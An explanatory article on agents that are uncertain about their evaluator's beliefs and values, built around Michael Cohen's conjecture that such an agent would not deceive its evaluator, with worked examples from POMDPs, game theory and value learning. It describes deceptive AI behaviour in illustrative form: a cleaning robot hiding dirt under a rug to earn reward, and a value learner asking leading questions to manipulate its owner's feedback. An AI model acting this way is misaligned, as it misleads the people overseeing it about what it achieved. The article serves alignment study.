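# Agents that are uncertain about their evaluator's prior and utility function

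## What does it mean for an agent to be uncertain about its evaluator?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal. Designers can rarely specify everything they want an agent to do, so many rely on an evaluator, a person or another system that watches the agent and gives it a numerical reward after each step. A conventional agent tries to maximize its total reward. An agent that is uncertain about its evaluator instead treats each reward as evidence about what the evaluator values and believes. It assumes that the evaluator prefers some states of the world to others but cannot see everything, and that each reward depends on both those preferences and that incomplete view. Because the agent doesn't know the evaluator's values or initial beliefs, it assigns probabilities to the possibilities and updates them as it receives rewards.

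Interest in such agents comes from a worry about deception. An agent that wants high rewards can earn them by producing good results or by making poor results look good. *Not Deceiving the Evaluator*, a short technical post by the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen, describes an agent that is uncertain about its evaluator's values and starting beliefs, and conjectures that it would not try to deceive the evaluator. Most of the ideas behind this agent come from earlier work in decision theory and game theory.

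### Who sees what

Cohen sets the scene with an agent, an environment and an evaluator. The environment is everything outside the other two, and at any moment it is in some state, meaning the full condition of the world at that time. All three have access to the same record of past actions, observations and rewards, and each adds one kind of entry to it. A single step runs like this:

1. The agent reads the record and picks an action.
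2. The environment moves to a new state, which may depend on the action, and gives off an observation, such as a camera image.
3. The evaluator takes in the action and the observation, forms a view of what state the world has reached, and reports a reward.

The next step then begins, with one more action, observation and reward in the record. The record never includes the state, so the agent and the evaluator must both infer it from that same record.

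That last feature is a modelling choice, and it differs in other work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people's judgements of a system's behaviour stand in for a written goal. In its model, the trained system sees the whole state while the human judge sees only observations, so the human can make mistakes just because they see less. Cohen's evaluator sees as much as the agent does, so any disagreement between them about the state must come from what each believed beforehand.

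### Acting without seeing the state

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is the standard mathematical description of a world whose state the agent cannot see. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, explain POMDPs with a problem about a tiger.

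An agent faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with something valuable. There are two states (tiger on the left, tiger on the right) and three actions (open the left door, open the right door, listen). A transition rule gives the probability of each next state. Listening leaves the tiger where it is, while opening a door ends the round and places the tiger at random for the next one. An observation rule gives the probability of each possible observation. When the agent listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85 and on the wrong side with probability 0.15.

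Nothing in the description so far makes one outcome better than another. Kaelbling and colleagues add a fixed table of payoffs: +10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening. (They call these numbers rewards, but "payoff" is safer here because we use "reward" for something an evaluator reports.) Without the table, the model is a "POMDP without reward", which has states, actions, transitions and observations but no payoffs. Cohen's construction starts from a world of this kind. The evaluator supplies the numbers from outside, and the agent has to work out how the evaluator arrives at them.

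With the payoff table back in place, the tiger problem also shows how an agent should form beliefs and act on them. Before listening, the agent gives each side a probability of 0.5. This is its prior. It then hears the tiger on the left. The probability of hearing that if the tiger really is on the left, 0.85, is the likelihood of the evidence under that hypothesis; under the other hypothesis the likelihood is 0.15. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

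P(left, given the sound) = (0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.85

The result is the posterior, which becomes the prior for whatever the agent hears next. A second growl from the left raises it to about 0.97.

The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. With no information, opening a door is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45, far worse than the −1 for listening. After one growl from the left, opening the right-hand door is worth 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−100) = −6.5, so listening is still better. After two growls from the left, opening the right-hand door is worth about +6.7, so the agent should open it. Kaelbling and colleagues find the same pattern when the problem repeats indefinitely and later rewards count for slightly less. The agent should keep listening until it has heard two more growls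 from one side than from the other. A rule like this, which picks an action for every possible history, is called a policy. If listening is right only 65 per cent of the time, the best policy is to wait for a margin of five growls.

The framework treats actions that gather information like any other actions. The agent listens when it expects the information to increase its later reward by more than the penalty for listening. It doesn't need to remember each growl, because its current probabilities over states contain all the information from its history about where the tiger is.

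### Utility, belief and reward

When an evaluator replaces the payoff table, there are three numbers instead of one. Suppose a cleaning robot and its evaluator both watch the room the robot is cleaning through the same camera. The floor may be clean, have dirt in plain view, or have dirt under the rug from before the robot arrived. The camera cannot see under the rug. The evaluator values a clean room at 10 and either kind of dirty room at 0.

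| State of the room | Camera image | Value to the evaluator | Evaluator's prior | Evaluator's posterior after a tidy image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | tidy | 10 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Dirt under the rug | tidy | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Dirt in view | littered | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The image comes back tidy, and there is in fact dirt under the rug.

The true value of this state is 0 by the evaluator's own standards, whether or not she ever lifts the rug. A utility function is a rule that assigns such values. Strictly, it assigns them to sequences of states, since an evaluator may care how a room got clean as well as whether it is clean, but one state is enough for this example.

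Given her beliefs, she would assign a value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Her reasoning is correct, because a tidy image rules out visible litter and leaves the other two possibilities in the same proportion as before, nine to one.

The reward is the number the evaluator reports, which need not be 9. In Cohen's model, she draws one possible history at random from her posterior and reports its utility. In this room, she would report 10 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. So the true value is 0, her expected value is 9, and the reward is usually 10. In other models, she reports the average or expresses a preference between two pieces of behaviour.

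An agent that maximises reward has no reason to change the room, because only the last of these matters for its objective. If the agent instead maximises the evaluator's utility, the first is what matters, and by that standard the robot has achieved nothing. But such an agent can observe only the reward, so it must infer the evaluator's utility from it.

The gap between true value and believed value evens out over time provided the evaluator's beliefs come from a correct model of the world. Kaelbling and colleagues make this argument about a related puzzle, in which a POMDP agent that plans using its beliefs appears to collect payoffs merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that the agent's beliefs come from a correct model, so its probabilities match the real frequencies and the expected payoff it computes is the true one. Similarly, if one in ten tidy-looking rooms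 has dirt under the rug, the evaluator's score of 9 is wrong for every room but right on average. *When Your AIs Deceive You* describes a limiting case, which it calls unrealistic. A human who knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about how the environment works could give correct feedback without observing anything, by calculating what the policy would achieve on average.

Real evaluators do not have that guarantee. If nine in ten tidy-looking rooms have dirt under the rug, their true average value is 1, but an evaluator with the prior in the table keeps valuing them at 9. More tidy images will not correct her, because she would expect a tidy image whether or not there is dirt under the rug.

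A learning system that ignores all this will misinterpret human feedback. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, the human forms a belief about which states occurred from what she observed, and bases her feedback on the value she expects under that belief. The learning system applies the standard algorithm, which treats her feedback as if she had seen the states themselves. In the room example, it would learn that sweeping dirt under rugs is worth nearly as much as cleaning.

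### Two things the agent does not know

To avoid this error, an agent has to consider what the evaluator believed when she gave the reward. In Cohen's setup, the agent has the same record of actions and observations as the evaluator, and it assumes that she updates by Bayes' rule. But it doesn't know her initial-state prior, the probabilities she gave to the possible starting states before seeing anything. If it did, it could calculate her posterior at every later step.

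The prior can make a large difference. Suppose the robot starts with the table's first two figures swapped, 0.05 for a clean room and 0.45 for dirt under the rug, perhaps because its model of the building includes a previous cleaner who hid dirt there. After seeing the same tidy image, the robot gives 0.9 to dirt under the rug and the evaluator gives 0.1, although both have applied Bayes' rule correctly. A human evaluator's prior covers everything she brings to the task from her life up to then, including her beliefs about how cleaners behave.

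The agent is also uncertain about the evaluator's utility function. The robot may not know whether she wants a clean floor, or whether she minds dirt nobody can see.

The two uncertainties are hard to separate because a single low reward could mean either that the evaluator dislikes the current state or that she thinks they are in a different one. Suppose that the robot is now in a room it has good reason to think is clean, and the evaluator reports 0. She may agree that the room is clean but dislike it that way, perhaps because she wanted her papers left on the floor in the order she had put them. Or she may want a clean room very much but think this one is dirty, because she was suspicious of the rug from the start.

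If the evaluator dislikes clean floors, the robot should stop cleaning them. If she doubts that the floor is clean, the robot has been doing the right thing and her information is wrong. A robot that took her beliefs for granted would consider only the first explanation, so in the second case it would wrongly conclude that clean floors are worthless to her.

The same ambiguity is more dangerous when the reward is high. If she gives a 10 to a room with dirt under the rug, she may not mind hidden dirt, or she may not know it is there. A robot that considered only the first explanation would conclude that it can leave the dirt there, and would keep doing so.

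For this reason, the agent cannot estimate the evaluator's values first and its beliefs afterwards. It has to assign a probability to each pair of possible prior and utility function, and judge each pair by how likely it made the rewards the agent received. Cohen's agent does this for every prior and every utility function that a computer program could specify.

### Beliefs about beliefs in game theory

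Game theorists have had a standard way to model beliefs about other people's beliefs since the late 1960s. The economist John Harsanyi wanted to analyse games in which the players lack information about one another's payoffs, options or knowledge. These games lead to an infinite regress, because my best move depends on what I think you believe, which depends on what you think I believe, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) explains that Harsanyi solved this by giving each player a "type", which represents all of that player's private information and determines what the player believes about the other players' types. Because those types also determine beliefs, a short list of types can encode the whole infinite hierarchy of beliefs.

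The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example in which Ann and Bob each choose one of two actions without seeing the other's choice. If Ann plays "up" and Bob plays "left", each gets 3; if they play "down" and "right", each gets 1; otherwise both get nothing. Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to be either of two types. One type is certain that she will play up, and the other gives that a probability of only 0.2. She expects the first type to play left with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.8, so overall she expects left with probability 0.9. Her expected payoff is therefore 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from playing up and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 from playing down. She doesn't need to learn Bob's type, because she averages over the types as the agent at the two doors averages over the tiger's positions.

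In Harsanyi's terms, an evaluator's type is her prior together with her utility function, and Cohen's agent assigns probabilities to these types. In the games economists usually build on Harsanyi's idea, every player picks the action that serves them best given their beliefs about the others. Cohen's agent instead assumes that its evaluator turns her beliefs and values into rewards by a fixed rule, without considering how the agent will react. The agent therefore has beliefs about her beliefs about the state, but the nesting goes no further.

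## How is an agent built that doubts both the prior and the utility function?

To consider evaluators with very different beliefs, an agent needs a description of the world that can express all of those beliefs. *Not Deceiving the Evaluator* therefore describes the world first, then the priors and utility functions the evaluator might have, how she turns them into rewards, and what the agent tries to achieve. The notation below is reconstructed from the post's prose, so Cohen's symbols may differ.

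### One world that contains the others

*Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (2018) includes a probability distribution over starting states in its definition of a POMDP without reward. Cohen's construction doesn't need a shared distribution, because the agent and the evaluator each have their own beliefs about the starting state.

The states, actions, observations and rules all come from a single POMDP, W, which Cohen calls universal. W includes every POMDP that a computer program could specify and whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, perhaps without end. If we draw each POMDP as a diagram, with dots for states and arrows for possible transitions, then W's diagram contains all the smaller ones. The arrows inside each smaller diagram already account for all the probability, so an agent that starts inside one never leaves it.

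This turns any question about how the world works into a question about which state the agent started in. Suppose the agent at the two doors doesn't know whether its hearing is right 85 per cent of the time or only 65 per cent. W contains both versions of the problem, so there are four possible starting states: tiger on the left or right, with good or poor hearing. Listening teaches the agent about its hearing as well as about the tiger, because it hears two growls in a row from the same side 74.5 per cent of the time if its hearing is good, but only 54.5 per cent of the time if it is poor.

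An initial-state prior over W therefore covers beliefs about how things behave, as well as where they are on the first day. If one evaluator thinks that cameras are always reliable and another thinks that cleaning robots habitually hide dirt, this framework represents their disagreement as different probabilities for the starting states in W.

Cohen also has the state fully determine each observation. The agent's senses can still be unreliable, because the state can include the error. For example, "tiger on the left, growl heard on the right" is a separate state, and listening when the tiger is on the left leads to that state with probability 0.15.

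### The three unknowns

The agent doesn't know the evaluator's prior ν, her utility function u, or the starting state s₀. The prior is a probability distribution over the starting states in W, and the utility function gives a number to every finite sequence of states in W. Both can be anything a program could compute.

The agent considers only priors that programs can compute, because all possible programs can be numbered. It can then give every one of them some probability and still have the total come to one, for instance by giving 1/2 to the first, 1/4 to the second, 1/8 to the third, and so on. The set of all priors, computable or not, is too large for this. Cohen requires that every computable prior start with a probability above zero. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero, so the agent could never come to believe in a prior it had ruled out at the start.

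We can write the agent's initial probability for a combination of the three unknowns as w(s₀, ν, u). Cohen describes the agent's beliefs about states, priors and utility functions separately, and doesn't say whether they are independent, meaning that learning one would tell the agent nothing about the others. If they are, the agent can simply multiply:

w(s₀, ν, u) = w(s₀) × w(ν) × w(u)

The separate descriptions suggest this reading, but nothing else in the construction depends on it.

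Assuming independence would change how the agent behaves, though. A reward depends on the actions and observations in the record, which the agent already has, and on the evaluator's prior and values. If the prior and values are independent of the true starting state, the agent can learn nothing about the world from its rewards. Suppose the evaluator has worked in the building for years and is suspicious of the rug. An agent that assumes independence might infer her suspicion from the rewards she gives, but would not become more suspicious itself. An agent that thinks evaluators' beliefs tend to follow the facts would take a low reward as a reason to look under the rug. Assuming that ν and u are independent would have a similar effect, because the agent would ignore the possibility that people who hate dirt are also quicker to suspect it.

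### Where the agent thinks rewards come from

Given a starting state, a prior, a utility function and a policy π for the agent, the construction generates a whole history. At each step t, the policy picks an action, W gives the probabilities of the next state, and that state determines the observation. The evaluator updates ν on all the actions and observations so far, draws one sequence of states, s̄, from her posterior, and reports its utility as the reward:

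r_t = u(s̄)

The bar distinguishes the sequence she draws from the one that really occurred.

Each reward rates the whole sequence of evenings so far, and the evaluator draws a new sequence every time. Suppose she values each clean evening at 10, and the room looks tidy on three evenings in a row. On Monday she draws a clean floor and reports 10. On Tuesday she draws a sequence in which there was dirt under the rug all along, and reports 0 for the two evenings. On Wednesday she draws three clean evenings and reports 30. Her rewards vary widely although nothing in the room has changed and her beliefs have hardly changed.

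No human evaluator works like this. Cohen acknowledges that the evaluator would have to write down her utility function and sample from her own beliefs. The agent only has to believe that she does this. In practice, a person would sit at a computer, read the record and type in numbers, and nobody would need to describe her mathematically. Methods that learn values by watching people have a harder task, because they must identify a human in the environment and decide which of her movements count as choices.

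The drawback of this convenience is that the agent's model places the evaluator outside the world. None of its hypotheses allows for someone else entering the rewards, or for the agent's actions tiring or frightening the evaluator into entering different ones. The agent will interpret any reward it receives as an honest report from an evaluator with some combination of beliefs and values.

### What the agent tries to achieve

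At the start, the agent chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ w(s₀, ν, u) × E[ u(s₀, s₁, …, s_m), given π, s₀, ν and u ]

The sum runs over every possible starting state, prior and utility function. For each combination, the agent works out which sequences of states the policy would lead to, averages their utilities according to u, and weights that average by the probability of the combination. The number m is the horizon, and anything that happens after step m has no effect on the agent's choice.

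The states in this formula have no bar because they are the ones that actually occur, and the reward doesn't appear. One robot in the cleaning example gives a probability of 0.9 to dirt under the rug. Suppose it knows that the evaluator gives this a probability of only 0.1 and values a clean room at 10. If the robot stops work after the tidy image, it expects a reward of 0.9 × 10 = 9 but a utility of only 0.1 × 10 = 1, so it has good reason to lift the rug.

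Rewards matter to an agent with this objective because they help it tell which combination of s₀, ν and u is real. The agent has to choose one policy for all the combinations before it knows this, but the policy can respond to rewards, so it can treat evaluators who seem to like clean floors differently from those who don't. If the agent already knew s₀, ν and u, it could ignore rewards. It would best serve an evaluator known to love clean floors by cleaning them, whatever rewards she typed. Cohen's conjecture that the agent would not deceive its evaluator is also based on the agent's need for rewards to tell these cases apart.

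Cohen notes that one can also write the agent's choice as an expectimax, a calculation that works backwards from the horizon. For each complete record the agent might end up with, the calculation averages the utility over the state sequences and utility functions still possible. One step earlier, it finds the action with the best average over the observations and rewards that could follow, and it repeats this back to the start. This gives the same policy, because the agent's later beliefs are its original beliefs updated by Bayes' rule. The agent therefore never has a reason to abandon its original plan.

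When an agent adds up the values of different utility functions, their scale matters. Doubling every number in a single utility function doesn't change which choices are best. In a sum, however, a utility function with larger numbers has more influence whenever the agent has to compromise between hypotheses. Without common bounds on the numbers, such as 0 and 1, the sum over infinitely many utility functions might not be finite.

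### An example with eleven states

One reader of Cohen's post worked out a small example that shows how the objective makes the agent learn. The world has eleven states, labelled 0 to 10, and starts in state 0. There are eleven actions with the same labels, and each moves the world to the state with its label. The agent acts twice, and both it and the evaluator see the label of each new state. The evaluator's utility is either the sum of the labels over time or the negative of that sum, and the agent thinks these are equally likely.

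| Policy | Utility if she likes high labels | Utility if she dislikes them | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, then 5 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| 0, then 10 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| 1, then follow the reward | 11 | −1 | 5 |
| 5, then follow the reward | 15 | −5 | 5 |
| 10, then follow the reward | 20 | −10 | 5 |

"Follow the reward" means choosing 10 after a positive reward and 0 after a negative one. A policy that ignores the reward is worth 0, because whatever it gains under one utility function it loses under the other. If the agent instead begins with a nonzero action a and then follows the reward, its expected utility is

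½ × (a + 10) + ½ × (−a + 0) = 5

The first action cancels out, so it can have any nonzero label. If it is labeled 0, both utility functions give a reward of 0 and the agent learns nothing.

If the agent knew the utility function from the start, it would choose 10 twice or 0 twice, for an expected utility of ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10. Because it has to learn by acting, its expected utility is only half of that. The loss matters less over a longer period, since each extra step after the first reward adds another 5 to the expected utility.

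The first action, a, cancels out of the expected utility only because the two utility functions have the same scale. Suppose instead that the evaluator who dislikes high labels has a utility of minus two times the sum. Following the reward then has an expected utility of ½ × (a + 10) + ½ × (−2a) = 5 − a/2. The agent should now begin with 1, the smallest action that reveals the sign, which gives an expected utility of 4.5, compared with 0 for beginning with 10.

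In the example, everyone knows the starting state and sees every later one, so the evaluator's posterior is always correct and the reward is the true utility of what has happened. The same policies would therefore work equally well for an agent maximising its total reward. The example shows why the agent would experiment to learn what the evaluator values, but the agent has no opportunity to exploit a mistake in her beliefs about the state.

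### Dewey's value-learning agent

Daniel Dewey described an agent with an uncertain utility function in *Learning What to Value* (2011). His value-learning agent has a set of possible utility functions, each of which scores a complete history of actions and observations. In a simplified form, the agent values a policy at

Σ P(h, given π) × Σ P(U, given h) × U(h)

The outer sum runs over the histories h that could result from the policy. The inner sum runs over the utility functions U, each weighted by how likely it is to be the right one given h.

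Dewey doesn't specify P(U, given h), the part of the design that determines what counts as evidence about values. A careless choice can give the agent an incentive to distort that evidence. Suppose that a robot can sweep a floor perfectly but mop it only moderately well. Sweeping has a utility of 10 if its owner wants sweeping, mopping has a utility of 6 if she wants mopping, and the wrong job has a utility of 0. There is an 80 per cent chance that she wants mopping. If the robot asks her neutrally, she will tell it the truth, but if it asks a leading question, she will always say "sweep".

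Now suppose its designers define P(U, given h) so that whatever she says determines what is valuable. The robot then expects 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8 from the neutral question and 10 from the leading one, so it asks the leading one. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* describes the general problem that an agent maximising a reward function while still learning it from a human also optimises her feedback, and can manipulate her to influence what it learns.

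Cohen's agent would ask the neutral question. In his construction, the evaluator's utility function is a fact about her from the beginning, with a probability that doesn't depend on what the agent does. The agent works out how likely each utility function was to produce the rewards it received, and updates by Bayes' rule. An answer she would give regardless of what she wanted doesn't change these probabilities. After the leading question, the robot would still think there was an 80 per cent chance that she wanted mopping. Sweeping would be worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 and mopping 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, both less than the 6.8 it expects from asking neutrally.

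An agent that updates by Bayes' rule cannot expect its own actions to make a convenient utility function more probable. Under every policy, its later probability for any utility function u, averaged over the evidence it might receive, equals its present one. This doesn't prevent the agent from influencing what the evaluator believes about the state.

The two designs are otherwise compatible. Dewey's utility functions score the record h of what the agent did and saw, while Cohen's score the underlying states, but one can be translated into the other. For each of Cohen's utility functions u, let U(h) be the average value of u over the state sequences that could have produced h, assuming u is the right function. Let P(U | h) be the agent's posterior probability for u. Dewey's formula then gives every policy the same value as Cohen's does. On this reading, Cohen's agent is a value-learning agent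 that assumes its evidence about values comes from someone who has unknown beliefs about the state and reports the utility of what she thinks has happened.

### Inverse Reward Design

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and colleagues offered a different theory of that evidence in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). In their setup, a designer writes a reward function for a robot with a particular training environment in mind, but the robot later works in a different environment. It treats the written function as evidence of what she wants, and assumes that she chose it because it would produce good behaviour in the training environment.

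The main example in Inverse Reward Design is a robot that has to cross varied terrain to reach a target. The designer pictures grass and dirt paths, and writes a reward function that makes the robot prefer the paths. She forgets about lava, so a robot that took her function literally might drive straight across it. A robot using Inverse Reward Design recognises that the training environment had no lava. Reward functions that punish, reward or ignore lava would all have led to the same behaviour there, so her choice of function gives no evidence of how she values lava. The robot therefore remains uncertain and takes a route around it.

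Both the robot in Inverse Reward Design and Cohen's agent interpret the evaluator's numbers according to what she had in mind when she gave them. Inverse Reward Design assumes that she was thinking of the training environment, while Cohen's agent has to infer this and considers every computable prior she might hold. If Cohen's agent were sure that the evaluator was certain she was in the training environment, it would probably behave much like the robot. It would learn from her rewards how she values the states in that environment, but would get little direct evidence about how she values any others.

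The two agents would behave differently, however. The robot in Inverse Reward Design receives a complete reward function once, before it starts work, whereas Cohen's agent receives a single number at every step and can choose actions that make the next number more informative. The robot also chooses the route with the best worst-case outcome across a sample of the reward functions it considers plausible. Cohen's agent maximises the average, so it would cross the lava if it thought a large benefit was likely enough to outweigh the possible harm.

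### Why no computer could run the agent

The agent cannot be built exactly as described because it considers too wide a range of worlds, priors and utility functions. No program can list all the computable worlds without including things that are not worlds. This is true even for simple worlds that show one of two images at each step and involve neither chance nor the agent's actions. Suppose a program could list exactly these worlds. We could then write another program that at step 1 shows the opposite of what world 1 on the list shows, at step 2 the opposite of what world 2 shows, and so on. This program would be a computable world that differs from every world on the list, so the list would be incomplete. A similar argument applies to priors and utility functions.

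Theorists usually get around this by also admitting programs that may run forever without producing an answer. That makes a list possible, but a computer can then only approximate the agent's probabilities and can't determine how close it is. If the imagined evaluator's prior gives some probability to every starting state in W, no program can carry out her updating exactly either, yet the agent assumes that she, a person, has done so.

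Planning would take a lot of computation even in a simplified version. With two actions, two possible observations and two possible rewards, a three-step policy has to specify an action for 21 situations (1 at the first step, 4 at the second and 16 at the third), so there are about two million policies. A fourth step raises the number of situations to 85 and the number of policies to about 4 × 10²⁵. Expectimax avoids checking every policy, but each added step still multiplies the number of possible continuations by eight.

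AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and maximises its reward, is uncomputable for similar reasons. Research has also shown that AIXI doesn't explore enough to correct badly chosen initial probabilities, so their bias can last for ever. Cohen's agent needs initial probabilities for evaluators' priors and utility functions as well as for worlds. Cohen rules out assigning zero to any computable prior but doesn't otherwise say how to choose these probabilities. A working version would have to replace each infinite set with a manageable list, and would then misinterpret an evaluator whose beliefs or values were too far from everything listed.

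## What can rewards tell the agent about the evaluator?

Even an agent that could consider every possible evaluator would learn about its actual evaluator only by comparing how probable its rewards would be under each candidate. If two evaluators with opposite values would give the same rewards with the same probabilities, the agent cannot learn from any number of rewards which one it is working for.

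The agent keeps a probability for each pair of a prior ν and a utility function u. When a reward r arrives, it updates all the pairs together:

w(ν, u | r) ∝ w(ν, u) × P(r | ν, u)

The symbol ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they sum to one. The last factor is the likelihood. In *Not Deceiving the Evaluator*, the evaluator draws a sequence from her posterior and reports its utility. The likelihood is therefore the total probability that an evaluator with prior ν, after seeing the record so far, gives to the sequences that have utility exactly r under u.

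### Two evaluators with the same rewards

This example, which is ours and not Cohen's, shows how evaluators with opposite values can give the same rewards. The world is in one of two states, G or B, and stays there. The utility function u₁ gives G a value of 1 and B a value of 0, and u₂ does the reverse. The prior p₁ gives G a probability of 0.9, and p₂ gives it 0.1. The agent starts with a probability of 0.25 for each of the four pairs of utility function and prior, and for now the observations reveal nothing about the state. We keep the numbers small by having the evaluator rate the state itself rather than a running total.

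| Evaluator | Chance that she reports 1 | Start | After one reward of 1 | After two | After both see G and she reports 1 again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants G, expects G (u₁, p₁) | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.494 | 0.988 |
| Wants G, expects B (u₁, p₂) | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| Wants B, expects G (u₂, p₁) | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0 |
| Wants B, expects B (u₂, p₂) | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.494 | 0 |

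The first two rewards make the agent nearly sure that the evaluator believes the world is the way she wants it. But the agent still has no idea which way that is. The total probability of u₁ is 0.5 at the start and after each of the two rewards, and it would still be 0.5 after a thousand.

Then an observation shows both of them that the state is G. Whatever the evaluator expected before, she now gives G a probability of 1, so she reports 1 if she wants G and 0 if she wants B. The agent can therefore learn her utility function from one reward. It can then use the earlier rewards to learn about her prior, since someone who wants G and kept reporting 1 must have expected G all along. If the observation had come before any rewards, the agent would never have learned her prior, because everyone who is sure of G and wants it gives the same reward. Cohen's argument that the agent gains from a well-informed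 evaluator starts from this effect of observations.

The agent could also resolve this difficulty by knowing more about her beliefs. If it knew that her prior was p₁, one reward of 1 would raise the probability of u₁ from 0.5 to 0.9, and a second would raise it to 0.988, without any observations. If it gave p₁ a probability of only 0.8, the same two rewards would raise the probability of u₁ to 0.74 and then 0.79. No run of rewards could take it above 0.8, because the agent can't become more confident about her utility function than it was about her prior.

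The example depends on p₂ swapping the probabilities that p₁ gives to G and B. If p₂ gave G a probability of 0.2, the four evaluators would report 1 with probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8, and an agent could tell them apart after seeing enough rewards. Cohen's agent cannot rely on such differences, because it considers every computable prior, including the swapped version of any prior over G and B.

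Observations don't always help in Cohen's full construction either. The universal world W contains every computable world, including one with two identical halves and no way to pass between them. An evaluator who is sure she is in the left half and one who is sure she is in the right half will interpret every observation in the same way. If the second values right-half states as the first values left-half states, their rewards will always match. But the second may value left-half states in any way, or not care about them. If everybody is in the left half, the agent can't find out from rewards whether its evaluator cares about anything that is actually happening. It can discount such evaluators only if its prior already made them improbable.

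### What rewards add to choices

Decision theorists have long known of a similar problem with choices. Leonard Savage showed in the 1950s that if a person's preferences among bets obey certain axioms, we can describe her as maximising expected utility with a unique set of probabilities. But her choices determine those probabilities only if we assume that a prize is worth the same to her in every state.

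The reason is simple arithmetic. The value of a bet is a sum of products, p(s) × u(s, x), where x is the prize she gets in state s. Halve the probability of a state, double the value of every prize in it, make the opposite adjustment elsewhere, and every bet is worth what it was before. Take three people, each indifferent between £10 if it rains and £10 if it stays dry:

| | Probability of rain | Value of £10 if it rains | Value of £10 if it stays dry |
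|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Beth | 0.25 | 3 | 1 |
| Cara | 0.75 | 1 | 3 |

For Beth, the bet on rain is worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 and the bet on dry weather is worth 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. For Cara, the bet on rain is worth 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 and the bet on dry weather is worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. Both bets are worth 0.5 to Ann, but multiplying all of someone's utilities by the same positive number doesn't change her choices, so all three would choose alike between any two bets of this kind.

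If Ann and Beth each get £10 whatever the weather, and report rewards as Cohen's evaluator does before anyone has looked outside, Ann always reports 1, while Beth reports 3 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. The agent can therefore tell them apart. A choice reveals only the product of probability and value, but a series of sampled rewards reveals the two separately, because the numbers are values and how often each one comes up is a probability. Rewards also fix the scale and zero point of an evaluator's utility function, which choices don't. An agent needs that scale and zero point to add up the values of different utility functions.

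But Cara's rewards are exactly like Beth's. From the rewards, the agent can learn that some state with probability 0.25 has value 3, but not which state it is. To find out, the agent needs the evaluator to see the weather. If it is raining, Beth will report 3 and Cara 1. The agent would learn less from an evaluator who reported her average, since Beth would always report 1.5, and so would someone who valued £10 at 1.5 in any weather.

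### When the reporting rule is unknown too

All of this assumes that the agent knows how the evaluator turns beliefs and values into rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show what happens without such an assumption. They consider a machine that tries to infer a person's preferences from her behaviour. They describe the person by a reward function R, which represents her preferences, and a "planner" p, which turns those preferences into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. The machine observes only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

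Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward function fits every pattern of behaviour. The one-line proof is that for any behaviour, there is a planner that produces it whatever the person wants, so any reward function fits the behaviour when paired with this planner. Watching her for longer doesn't help the machine, because the theorem assumes it already knows her behaviour perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result on corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the machine does, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that it can't rule out.

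One might hope that the machine could just prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Three of the simplest explanations are absurd:

- The person wants nothing and simply behaves as she does.
- She wants, at every moment, to do exactly what she is doing.
- She wants to avoid whatever she is doing, and always picks the worst option by her own standards.

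A realistic account of a human being, with her particular goals and biases, takes a longer program than any of these. Simplicity also can't rule out the opposite account, in which she has the reverse of her real preferences and a planner that reverses them again, because adding two minus signs hardly lengthens a program. The argument is only partly formal, since it needs a "reasonable" programming language and nobody has defined one precisely. Still, the absurd explanations are so short that choosing a different ordinary language seems unlikely to make the realistic one shorter than they are.

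The same reversal applies to rewards. In the example with G and B, suppose the evaluator sees that the state is G and reports 1. She may want G and report honestly, or want B and report the opposite of what she feels. Showing her more of the world won't help the agent distinguish these cases. Cohen's agent avoids the problem by assuming that she reports the utility of what she thinks has happened. Armstrong and Mindermann call something like this a "normative assumption", which is a claim about how wants relate to behaviour and can't be established by any observation. They think such assumptions could be simple, and point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions.

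### How people infer beliefs and desires

Psychologists have built models of how people make this inference. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, call it "fundamentally ill-posed", because a strong desire with a doubtful belief can lead to the same action as a weaker desire with a confident belief. Their example is Harold, who walks across campus to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have thought it was open, or he may have been almost certain it was closed but needed a book so badly that he went anyway.

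Their approach is to treat the person as a POMDP agent, work out how he would act under each combination of beliefs and desires, and apply Bayes' rule. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, write the update for a single action A as

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

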